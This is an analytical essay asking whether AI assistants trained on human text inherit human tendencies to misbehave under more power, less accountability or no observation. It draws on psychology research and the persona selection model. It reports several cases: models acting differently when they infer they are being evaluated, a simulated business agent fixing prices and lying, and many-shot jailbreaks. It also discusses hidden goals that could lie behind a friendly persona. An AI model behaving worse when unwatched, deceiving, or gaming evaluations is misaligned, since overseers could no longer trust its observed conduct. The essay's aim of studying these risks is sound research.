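# Whether models trained on human text inherit human responses to weakened constraints

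## The claim and what must be true for it to hold

A large language model learns to produce text by training on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people. Much of that writing, including histories of governments, court reports, novels and complaints about managers, describes how people treat each other. People often behave worse when they gain power over others, answer to nobody, or think nobody can see them, and writers have written a lot about this. A model may therefore learn this pattern, and an AI assistant built from the model may behave worse when its own constraints weaken.

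A developer mostly has to judge an assistant by how it behaves when it has little power and plenty of supervision. If its behavior depends on those conditions, good behavior under them is poor evidence of what it would do without them.

A weakened constraint is a situation in which an agent has more power over others, is less accountable, or is less likely to be watched. A conditional pattern is a tendency for agents of a certain kind to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Inheritance means that a model shows a conditional pattern because it learned the pattern from examples in human text, and this causal link is the hardest part of the claim to establish.

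### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. The training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve these predictions over a very large body of text. *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete.

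Predicting text well requires more than the word "autocomplete" suggests. In the longer technical version of *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires knowing how to multiply. They also describe a story completed by a base model (one that has only been through pretraining), in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. Completing the story this way requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

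David is a persona, meaning a character, human or artificial, whose words and actions a model can predict and therefore produce. A helpful assistant is also a persona. A base model given a transcript in which an "Assistant" answers a user's questions well tends to continue with more good answers. Marks and colleagues mention an early setup that used fourteen sample conversations this way.

In post-training, developers then train the model on dialogues and reward the responses they prefer. The character the model plays by default afterward is the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues think post-training refines a character the model could already play, though they are unsure how complete that account is. No set of training dialogues covers every situation. Where post-training gives no guidance, the model has only its pretraining prior, meaning what pretraining alone leads it to expect of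 such a character. If human responses to weakened constraints survive anywhere in a finished assistant, they most likely survive in those situations.

### Three ways for a constraint to weaken

The largest body of human evidence concerns power. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 813 samples and 269,534 participants, found support for the theory that power is associated with less inhibited behaviour. Such behaviour would include harmless acts, such as speaking up in a meeting. Zhang and Wei (2023) looked at misconduct more directly, pooling 132 samples, and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour and status with less.

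The evidence on accountability is more mixed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) defines accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, and under which rules. The standard review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), examines when having to answer to others reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse, and all three occur. Tetlock and Mellers list some studies in which accountable people estimated probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their views, and others in which they became defensive and clung to failing investments. Tetlock told Beck (2017) in an interview that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people think more self-critically. Accountability helps when people do not know what their audience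 believes and have not yet committed themselves, because they then have to anticipate objections. When they know what the audience believes, it is easier to agree.

Most of that research is about how people judge conduct rather than how they behave. *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* cites a more relevant experiment by De Cremer and Van Dijk, in which people who started with more money gave more to a common pool than people with less only when they had to account for their decisions. So "less accountability" can mean several different conditions, for people or for models, and a test has to specify who no longer answers to whom.

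The evidence on observation is thinner. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power, and found no significant overall effect on helping, giving and cooperating. But when others could see the behaviour, people who felt powerful were more generous than those who did not, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see it, they were less generous by 0.37 standard deviations, though the interval (−0.76 to 0.02) just includes zero.

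This is to be expected if powerful people care about their reputations, but the finding calls for some caution. Only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that made clear whether the behavior was visible. For five of the thirteen private results, the interval Zhu and colleagues report does not contain the estimate beside it, apparently because a sign was reversed in one column but not the other. The comparison also shows only how visibility changes the effect of power, not whether people in general behave worse when unseen.

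### The argument in five premises

The claim that assistants inherit this response needs all of the following:

1. People act worse under weakened constraints.
2. Human text describes this, and describes the circumstances along with the conduct.
3. Learning to predict that text gives a model the same dependence on circumstances.
4. Post-training leaves the dependence in the Assistant persona in at least some situations.
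5. A model that gains real power recognises its situation as one of that kind.

Premise 1 would fail if people behaved no worse in experiments that gave them power at random or removed observers at random. Random assignment matters because dishonest people may be better at getting promoted. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, argue for something like this. In one of their five studies, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and reported the total, knowing that 14 or more would get them into a better-paid follow-up. The rolls always totaled 12, so the 63 people who claimed 14 or more were lying. Senior employees lied more often, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Kim and Guinote controlled for how dominant each person was by temperament. The estimate fell only from 0.36 to 0.30, however, so this study is weak evidence that power has no effect. In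 two other studies, they assigned power at random and found inconsistent effects.

If selection explains most of the human pattern, a model would learn from text that powerful characters tend to be ruthless, rather than that decent characters become ruthless when they gain power. An Assistant persona with a settled character would then have less to inherit.

*Out of Control!?* describes another view, that power amplifies whatever dispositions a person already has. A 2024 experiment by Lamprinakos and four colleagues fits this view. In it, power raised or lowered cheating depending on which thoughts it reinforced. If this view is right, more power could even make a well-disposed assistant behave better.

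Premise 2 is about documents, so a researcher could check it by sampling a pretraining corpus. It would be false if misconduct appeared no more often around powerful or unwatched characters than around comparable others, or if writers usually left out the circumstances. There is some reason to expect documents to misrepresent real conduct, since undiscovered misconduct can't be reported and novelists can invent any amount of it. And because a model learns from what people wrote rather than from what they did, it could learn the pattern from a popular belief about power even if premise 1 were false. The practical danger would be much the same, but the model would have inherited people's beliefs about power rather than their responses to it.

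Researchers can test premise 3 by giving a base model many pairs of story openings that differ only in how much power a character has, or in whether anyone will find out what the character does. If the continuations show no more misconduct under weakened constraints, the premise fails. The story of David and Linda is not such a test, because it has no matching version in which Linda knows about David's ambitions. In a more demanding experiment, researchers would remove the relevant passages from the training text and retrain the model. If the pattern still appeared, those passages were not its source. The human effect may partly depend on hormones and the pursuit of status, but that refutes premise 3 only if the written record is too poor a guide to the resulting behaviour.

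Testing premise 4 requires the same comparison on the finished assistant, in situations both close to and far from its post-training. The premise would be much less plausible if the base model showed the dependence and the assistant showed none in any situation tested. Tests could not strictly refute it, because it says "at least some situations" and no finite set of tests covers every case. They could only make the remaining cases look rare or unimportant, so anyone defending the claim should say in advance which situations they mean.

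The remaining step is from descriptions of power to power itself. A novel's narrator may announce that the heroine is now in charge, but a deployed assistant might gain power through a password, wider permissions, or a supervisor who stops reading the logs. Premise 5 would fail if a model that shows the pattern in stories and staged scenes treated such changes as routine. "Recognises" need not imply awareness here. It is enough that whatever in the model responds to descriptions of power also responds to having it.

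### Other reasons a model might behave worse

If an assistant behaves worse when nobody holds it accountable, it may have inherited that tendency from examples of people in its training text, but there are four competing explanations.

One alternative explanation is that the model imitates stories about AI. It has learned that the Assistant is an AI, and fiction contains many treacherous machines. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal. This explanation also traces the behaviour to text, but to text about machines rather than people, so the remedy would be different. Training comparable models with only one of the two kinds of text removed would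 help to distinguish the explanations.

Another explanation is calculation. If misconduct brings a gain G, and the model expects a penalty C with probability p, then misconduct has a positive expected value whenever G is greater than p × C. Less oversight means a smaller p. Any agent that pursues a goal competently could work this out without human examples, and its behavior would then depend on circumstances in the way inheritance predicts. The two explanations predict different behavior when misconduct gains nothing. A calculating model has no reason to be rude to a subordinate or careless with a stranger's interests unless that advances its goal or saves it effort, whereas people with power sometimes behave this way even when they gain nothing.

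A model may also have learned the habit from reward. If post-training rewards a model for passing a test but only sometimes checks how it passed, cheating when no check is coming would bring more reward than honesty, and training would strengthen the cheating. Goal-directed behaviour can develop without human examples. Marks and colleagues point to game-playing networks that started from random settings, saw no human games, and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reward alone. If the habit comes from reward, it should be weak or absent in the base model and grow during the stage of training that rewards it.

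Finally, the model may be reacting to the test rather than to the weakened constraint. Researchers often look for misconduct with a honeypot evaluation, a staged situation that offers a model a harmful way to reach its goal. An unlocked door or an absent supervisor can look staged to a model, as it can to a person, and models can act on that suspicion. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its code only during evaluations. The model then did add them when it could infer that it was being evaluated. A model that thinks a scene is staged might misbehave because the scene seems to call for it, or it might behave unusually well. Researchers can vary how realistic the scene is and check whether the misconduct depends on the weakened constraint or on the model's suspicion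 of a test.

These explanations can be true together, and each predicts some misconduct in an unaccountable model, so bad behaviour alone does not show inheritance. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. It may have learned from text how business people act when no regulator is looking. It may also have played the part of a ruthless machine, worked out that collusion was profitable, carried over a habit from training that rewarded results, or believed the simulation was a game in which such moves were fair. Marks and colleagues mention no matching run with a regulator, so we cannot tell from this episode whether the missing constraint made a difference.

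## How predicting human text can teach behaviour that depends on circumstances

Premise 3 is that a model that learns to predict text also learns how the text depends on circumstances. This follows fairly directly from what a language model computes. The model takes a run of words, w₁ to wₙ, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where the bar means "given". A program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. A story describes an act in a longer run of words, so the model implicitly assigns probabilities to acts as well.

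Two stories might open with the treasurer of a sports club alone with the cash box. In one, the auditor is coming on Friday. In the other, nobody has checked the accounts for six years. If theft is more common in human stories when nobody checks, a model that gave it the same probability after both openings would overestimate it in the first story and underestimate it in the second. Training penalises both errors, so it pushes the model to expect more theft when nobody checks, even without explicit instruction about temptation. The model can learn this only if the difference appears often enough in the training text.

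The treasurer's behaviour also depends on her character, which the story may not have revealed yet, and on details of her situation that a reader would have to infer. A good predictor needs some estimate of both.

### Inferring who is writing and what is going on

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used an imaginary encyclopedia to show that a predictor can learn to infer which type of author is writing. Three types of author write the encyclopedia in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has one author, chosen at random, and lists statements that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labels for who wrote what.

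Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training set. A simple statistical readout of the network's internal state at the fifth step of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to infer the author's type, which nobody had labelled, and its output depended on that type, so it makes little sense to ask whether the network itself believed A or B.

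The encyclopedia's authors behave the same way whatever happens around them, so the experiment doesn't show how behaviour can depend on circumstances. For that, Andreas turns to work by Li and colleagues on models that predicted text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Li and colleagues could read the current state of the objects in a text from the models' internal activity, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied that state. They also edited the representation of a full beaker so that it counted as empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour it out.

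Honesty can depend on context too. Lin and colleagues, whose study Andreas also reviews, wrote questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, and fewer than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of these prompts included information about the questions, so the change came from what the prompt implied about the speaker.

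Andreas describes the findings as narrow slices of beliefs and goals rather than general representations of them. Even with Professor Smith, the model got 42% of the questions wrong, and the models are very weak by current standards. Still, the findings show that a system trained only to predict text can pick up who is acting and in what situation, and that both affect what it produces.

### The simulator and its characters

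Also in 2022, the essay "Simulators", by a writer using the name janus, gave this idea a vocabulary that many people still use. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, credit the essay and explain its main distinction, which is between the simulator and its simulacra. The simulator is the language model together with the procedure that draws words from it, and the simulacra are the characters that appear when it runs.

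Their best illustration is a game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot can give consistent answers without having chosen an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Shanahan and colleagues think of a chatbot's character in the same way. At any point many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some out or makes them less likely. They add that this describes behaviour, and they take no position on whether a model represents the characters internally.

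So when a model continues the story of the treasurer, she could turn out to be honest or dishonest until the text makes one of these likely. The sentence about the six years without an audit may help to do that.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". On their view, a chatbot that threatens its user is reproducing the behaviour of people in its training data, not revealing a hidden agent. They concede that this is less comforting once a chatbot can send email or use other tools, since role-played acts then have real effects. However, their paper is about base models and sets post-training aside, while people now mostly use assistants that have had a great deal of it.

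### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah's persona selection model extends the idea to those assistants, though they say most of it comes from earlier writers. In its formal version, they claim that pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, including various hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Post-training then acts as evidence. When developers train the model to give response y to input x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y become more probable and the others less so. The result is a narrower distribution over Assistant personas, whose behaviour largely determines what the AI assistant does.

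The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can keep shifting it. Marks and colleagues say they are not claiming that the Assistant is one coherent character across all contexts. They point to many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. On their account, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything, so the model continues by complying. If examples can shift the Assistant's behaviour in this way, a description of an unsupervised job might too, though more weakly.

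Part of the evidence comes from how models generalise. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. They trained another model to talk like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous Terminator of that film. Marks and colleagues explain all three results by asking what sort of character would produce the training responses. The Terminator result is the most relevant here because the model's behaviour changed with a circumstance that training had not covered.

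These explanations came after the results, and a flexible theory can explain many different results once they are known. For example, most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if the model had stayed friendly, someone could have said that it had inferred a well-meaning but sloppy programmer. The bird names are harder to dismiss, because it is difficult to think of a large group of modern writers who use them. But a prediction written down before the experiment would be stronger evidence than any of these explanations.

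Assistants sometimes act like people in ways that nobody seems to have trained. For example, they write "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues doubt that training rewarded this kind of response, since it appears to hurt performance. People also reason badly when they panic, so this looks like an inherited human response to circumstances. But the Pokémon example involves pressure rather than weakened constraints, and nobody has traced the behaviour to particular text.

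Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to break models' internal activity into "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Marks and colleagues list several features that respond both to the Assistant's own situation and to stories about other characters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "panic" feature is active when someone threatens to shut the model down and when the model processes text about people panicking. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts is active when the model does not reveal information it has and when a character in a story conceals their feelings. Some of these features also affect behaviour, as the Assistant becomes more secretive or sycophantic when researchers artificially strengthen the feature for that trait. Work on an "Assistant Axis" suggests that the Assistant sits close to helpful human professionals in a space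 of characters that exists before post-training.

This is probably the best evidence that the Assistant is built from the same features as the characters in human text, but it is incomplete. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than those created by post-training, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of features from pretraining. Some of the features active in the Assistant's conversations concern chatbots rather than people. And none of the examples they give is a feature for being in charge, or for being alone and unwatched, which would be the most useful kind for testing premise 3.

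Assistants also do things that no person would do. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both denied and affirmed that 3 + 5 = 8 within a few lines. Marks and colleagues explain such cases by comparing the model to an author of limited ability who tries to write a competent character and fails. This is plausible for arithmetic, but it also means that odd behaviour rarely counts against the theory, which makes the theory harder to test.

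### Whether the character is the whole story

Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it will keep working as post-training grows. They are also unsure whether it is complete, because some of an assistant's agency (which they define roughly as its pursuit of preferred outcomes) may belong to the language model that produces the Assistant persona rather than to the persona itself.

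One extreme view appears in a widely shared online picture of a shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals, possibly quite alien ones, and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no preferences about what the Assistant does. This second view is close to the position of Shanahan and colleagues, extended to finished assistants.

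Marks and colleagues describe a router, a simple mechanism that post-training might create for switching between personas. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. It could learn to change persona whenever a user loses interest, until it finds one that holds their attention. Engagement would then be a goal of the overall system even though no persona had it. In a similar example about deception, a model simulates Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever they come up. The user gets a misleading answer even though neither character has lied.

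A model might also be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant appears, and in some stories a decent character goes bad. Marks and colleagues mention *Breaking Bad*, a television series about a teacher who becomes a drug lord. In such a story, the Assistant would not plan to become corrupt, and examining its character at the start would reveal nothing wrong. This possibility matters more for weakened constraints than they suggest, because the story of a good man who gains power and is ruined by it is one of the most familiar plots.

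The main argument for the operating-system end is that adapting an existing character is easier than creating a new source of agency, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into wings, flippers and arms. By the end of pretraining, a model can already simulate many agents with different goals, and post-training mostly trains it to have conversations that a helpful, knowledgeable person could have. It remains unclear how far post-training only draws out what the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

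One reported experiment rules out the simplest version, in which a finished assistant is still purely a predictor of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless probability problem and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Across 50 variants it leaned towards the task it usually favours, while its base model typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. The experiment does not settle whether the model has preferences of its own, as the shoggoth view can explain it, or the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters, as the operating system view can.

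This dispute affects what an assistant's misbehaviour would tell us about inheritance. If an assistant misbehaves once supervision ends and the operating-system view is right, we should look for the cause in the character and the text that formed it. If some agency lies outside the character, the misbehaviour could instead come from a goal or a switching rule that reward created, and human text need not have taught it. Marks and colleagues say the persona selection model seemed no worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when developers scaled up post-training considerably, but they did not measure this. They expect the argument that post-training only draws out existing abilities to weaken as training grows.

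### A worse character, or the same character behaving worse

Even if the character is the whole story, a cue such as "nobody checks" can raise the chance of misconduct by two routes. It can make a worse character more likely, as when a reader of the treasurer's story starts to suspect that she was never honest. Call this selection. Or it can leave the character as she is and make her behave worse, which is a change of conduct. Both appear in the formula for the model's overall expectation:

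P(misuse | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(misuse | character, text)

The sum is over all characters that fit the text. In each term, selection affects the left factor and a change in conduct affects the right one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose human text about people in charge of money contains only scrupulous characters and opportunists.

| Invented figures | Scrupulous | Opportunist |
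|---|---|---|
| Share of all characters | 80% | 20% |
| Share of their texts that contain the cue "nobody checks" | 20% | 60% |
| Rate of misuse without the cue | 1% | 10% |
| Rate of misuse with the cue | 3% | 50% |

Out of 1,000 texts, 800 are about scrupulous characters, and 160 of those contain the cue. The other 200 are about opportunists, and 120 of those contain the cue. Opportunists therefore make up 120 of the 280 texts with the cue (43%), but only 80 of the 720 without it (11%). The overall rate of misuse is (640 × 1% + 80 × 10%) ÷ 720 = 2.0% without the cue and (160 × 3% + 120 × 50%) ÷ 280 = 23.1% with it. A model that had learned these texts perfectly would show the same increase.

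Misuse would rise by 6.2 points, to 8.2%, if the cue changed conduct but left opportunists at 11%, and by 2.9 points, to 4.9%, if it changed the mix of characters but nobody's conduct. Together, these effects account for 9.1 points of the full 21.1-point rise. The remaining 12 points appear because the cue raises the share of opportunists in the same situations where they behave worst.

Now suppose that post-training cuts the share of opportunists from 20% to 1% and changes nothing else. Misuse is then 1.0% without the cue and 4.4% with it. This is a big improvement, but the cue still multiplies misuse by about four. A developer who tested the model only under supervision would see the 1.0% rate and miss the 4.4% rate. Most of the remaining rise comes from the scrupulous character, whose rate would still go from 1% to 3% even if there were no opportunists left.

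Cues can also combine. This one is three times as common in texts about opportunists, so it triples the odds that the character is one. Four independent cues of the same strength would multiply the odds by 81 and bring the probability of an opportunist back up from 1% to 45%. Many-shot jailbreaks may work in roughly this way.

The example assumes that post-training only changes the mix of characters. Developers could also lower the 3% directly by training the Assistant in situations where nobody is checking. Which approach is more useful depends on whether the cue raises misuse mainly by changing which character the model plays or by changing how that character behaves, and the overall rate of misuse can't show this. A better test would give the model a long record of the character behaving scrupulously before adding the cue. The cue would then have little effect on which character the model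 plays, so any remaining rise in misuse would probably come from a change in the character's conduct.

Some cases could fit either route. A treasurer who is honest only while someone is watching could count as a good person who changed or as an opportunist whose character the cue revealed. Psychologists have the same difficulty classifying senior employees who cheat.

### Teaching a conditional pattern by describing it

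The evidence so far shows that models infer characters and situations, and the rest of the case is an argument about what a predictor should learn. A more direct test is to add a pattern to a model's training text and see whether the model then acts on it.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this in *Taken out of context*. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and trained models on descriptions of them. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They asked the model to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary question in English, such as one about the weather, without mentioning German. To succeed, the model had to act on the description it had read, without writing out any reasoning first.

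At first, the training set only repeated the same descriptions, and accuracy was about 0%. The models began to succeed when Berglund and colleagues paraphrased each description in 300 different ways, and replacing even a tenth of the repetitions with paraphrases was enough to beat an untrained model's 2%. Larger models did better in both families tested (GPT-3 and LLaMA-1). The models also partly succeeded on a harder version, in which the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so they had to combine "Latent AI makes Pangolin" with "Pangolin answers in German".

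These are old models and the result is mainly of historical interest, but the need for paraphrases is suggestive, because people have described the corrupting effect of power in many different ways, in histories, novels and office gossip. That is the sort of variety that helped these models.

Pangolin's behaviour depends on its identity, not its circumstances. In the type-hint experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), described earlier, the training documents linked using type hints to being evaluated, and the model then behaved accordingly. The method is a form of synthetic document training, which means further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text, with the aim of changing what a model expects. Of the evidence here, this experiment comes closest to showing that text can teach a conditional pattern, and its condition, being evaluated, is a kind of observation.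 However, the summary by Marks and colleagues gives no rates and does not say whether the model was trained in any other way, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the documents alone.

Ordinary pretraining text also contains a growing number of documents about AI assistants, and many written by them. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* applies the persona selection model to this and argues that training a model on an earlier model's answers leads it to adopt the kind of persona that gave them. If so, an assistant could learn from its predecessors to behave worse when unsupervised, and they may or may not have learned this from people. That would make it harder for researchers to establish where the habit started.

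Three differences make it harder to extend the type-hint result to the claim about power. Hua and colleagues' documents described the model by name, whereas most writing about power describes people, so a model would have to apply what it had learned about people to an AI assistant. The documents also stated the rule explicitly, whereas readers of human text mostly have to infer it from examples, many of which contradict it. Finally, developers have no reason to train away type hints, which are harmless, but they work hard to train away dishonesty, so a habit of cheating when nobody checks would have to survive training against it.

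## Checking what text says about power against how people behave

A model can learn only from conduct that somebody has written about, and people rarely choose what to write about by how common it is. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term reporting bias for the gap between how often something happens and how often text mentions it. Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". The text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles in the United States crashed about 650 times as often per mile.

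Their explanation is that people leave out what their listeners already expect and talk about what interests them. A treasurer who doesn't steal from the cash box has done what everyone expected, so people seldom write about her.

### Which way the distortions push

For inheritance, what matters is how much more misconduct appears in text about powerful or unwatched people than in text about others. This depends on how people behave and on what writers select. If "odds" means cases of misconduct divided by cases of restraint, then:

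odds in text = odds in life × (chance that misconduct reaches print ÷ chance that restraint does)

Suppose people with power misuse money in 6% of cases and people without power do so in 4%. These figures and the selection rates below are invented.

| What writers select | Misuse in text, with power | Misuse in text, without power |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in proportion | 6% | 4% |
| Misuse 10 times as readily as restraint, for everyone | 39% | 29% |
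| Misuse 30 times as readily for the powerful, 10 times for others | 66% | 29% |
| Misuse 5 times as readily for the powerful, 10 times for others | 24% | 29% |

In the second row, writers underreport ordinary restraint equally for everyone, yet the gap grows from two percentage points to nearly ten.

History, news and fiction probably skew text towards the third row. A minister who fiddles her expenses is far more likely to make the front page than a clerk who does the same. Historians write more about tyrants than about competent mayors, and a duke who always behaves reasonably gives a novelist little plot. Popular psychology adds to the skew when people keep repeating famous findings that larger studies have failed to reproduce, such as the claim that standing in a "power pose" changes hormones and the appetite for risk.

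Undetected misconduct has the opposite effect. Powerful people can often hide what they do or discourage others from reporting it, and in the fourth row this is enough to reverse the pattern. The problem is worse when studying the effect of being watched, because almost all factual accounts of unwatched misconduct describe cases that somebody discovered later, and the other accounts are fiction.

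The effect of moral comment is harder to determine. Writers who describe an abuse of power usually condemn it, so a model learns the condemnation along with the act. It might then predict more abuse from powerful characters in general, but less from one whom the text has established as good. Developers try to present the Assistant as that kind of character.

On balance, text probably exaggerates how strongly people respond to power, since so much writing about rulers and bosses concerns their abuses. It is unclear whether text exaggerates or understates how people behave when unobserved. Counts of murders and plane crashes can't settle either question. But if this guess about power is right, a model learns about people as writing describes them, and people so described may respond to power more strongly than real people do.

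### Whether models copy the distortions

Models do more than count phrases, so they need not copy every distortion in their training text. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early models were fairly good at judging common things that people seldom mention, but overestimated very rare things even more than their training text did. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias may also help explain why models have trouble telling unlikely events from likely ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias.

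Colour may be an easy case, though. Someone who bothers to mention a green banana knows that most ripe ones are yellow, and their wording often shows it. Gordon and Van Durme proposed using such clues. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Similarly, "she ran the charity for thirty years and never took a penny" implies that some directors take money. But this shows only what the writer expected of directors, and the writer may be wrong. A model that corrects perfectly for what people leave out could still learn their mistaken beliefs about power.

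### Comparing people, predictions and models

Researchers could find out what a model has learned by running the same experiment three ways. First, they would give power to randomly chosen participants and measure how much more those participants cheat than the rest. Next, they would describe the experiment to people with no training in psychology and ask them to predict the result. Finally, they would have a model write about the same situation and measure how much more its characters cheat when they have power.

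Suppose that power raises cheating by 5 percentage points in real participants and that lay people predict a rise of 20. If cheating by the model's characters rises by about 5 points, the model has probably learned something about how people behave that lay people don't know. A rise of about 20 would suggest that the model reflects how people are described, and a rise of 40 would mean that it exaggerates even what lay people believe. No rise could mean that the model never learned the pattern or that post-training suppressed it, and testing the base model would help to tell which.

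The comparison is useful only where lay people predict behaviour incorrectly. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) suggest a similar test for stereotypes in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. If experiments show that two groups are equally skilled despite a strong stereotype, simulating the experiment tests whether a model has picked up the stereotype. For power, a good candidate is the finding by Zhu and colleagues that power made people more generous in public but apparently less generous in private.

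Predictions about behaviour are likely to overstate effects. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analysed forecasts by 640 professional behavioural scientists from five studies and found that the scientists systematically overestimated how well interventions work and how strong psychological effects are. Lay people may well do the same, though the studies did not include them. The result also means that text by experts cannot be relied on to correct popular belief.

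None of the studies below reports all three figures for power, but they do show how models' effects tend to compare with people's.

### When models stand in for participants

Aher and colleagues had GPT models write records of experiments with invented participants, who differed only in name and title. One of the experiments was Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake. In Milgram's study 26 of 40 people (65%) continued to the end, and in the simulation 75 of 100 did. With so few people in the original, chance could easily explain a difference of ten percentage points.

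The timing of the refusals differed more. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early, 18 did so at 300 volts, when the learner starts pounding on the wall, compared with 5 of Milgram's 14. The numbers are small, but the simulated participants seem to have reacted more uniformly to the most dramatic moment. The experiment is also not a close match for a weakened constraint, because the participant has power over the learner while an authority sits beside them and urges them on.

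Another simulation used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The largest model Aher and colleagues tried on this game followed the human pattern closely, rejecting most very low offers and accepting fair ones. But simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human experiments have found gender differences in this game, though not consistently, and a gap this wide seems to reflect a stereotype more than how people actually behave.

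Aher and colleagues also found what they call a hyper-accuracy distortion. When people guessed the melting point of aluminium in degrees Celsius, their answers varied widely, with a median of 240. Most participants simulated by the newer models gave the correct answer, 660. The original GPT-3, which had no post-training, gave widely varying answers with a median of 435. Aher and colleagues suspect that training for truthfulness caused the distortion, though they lacked details of how OpenAI had trained the models. If they are right, post-training can change how a model portrays other people as well as how it plays the Assistant, and it could also make an assistant understate human misconduct.

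Those models are now very old. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran a much larger test in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* They gave GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 the materials from 156 published experiments in psychology and management, and collected as many responses from each model as the original study had participants. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, meaning that the result was statistically significant and in the same direction. They reproduced 46–63% of the interaction effects, in which one condition changes the effect of another. The lower range is the relevant one here because the finding that power reduces generosity only in private would be an interaction.

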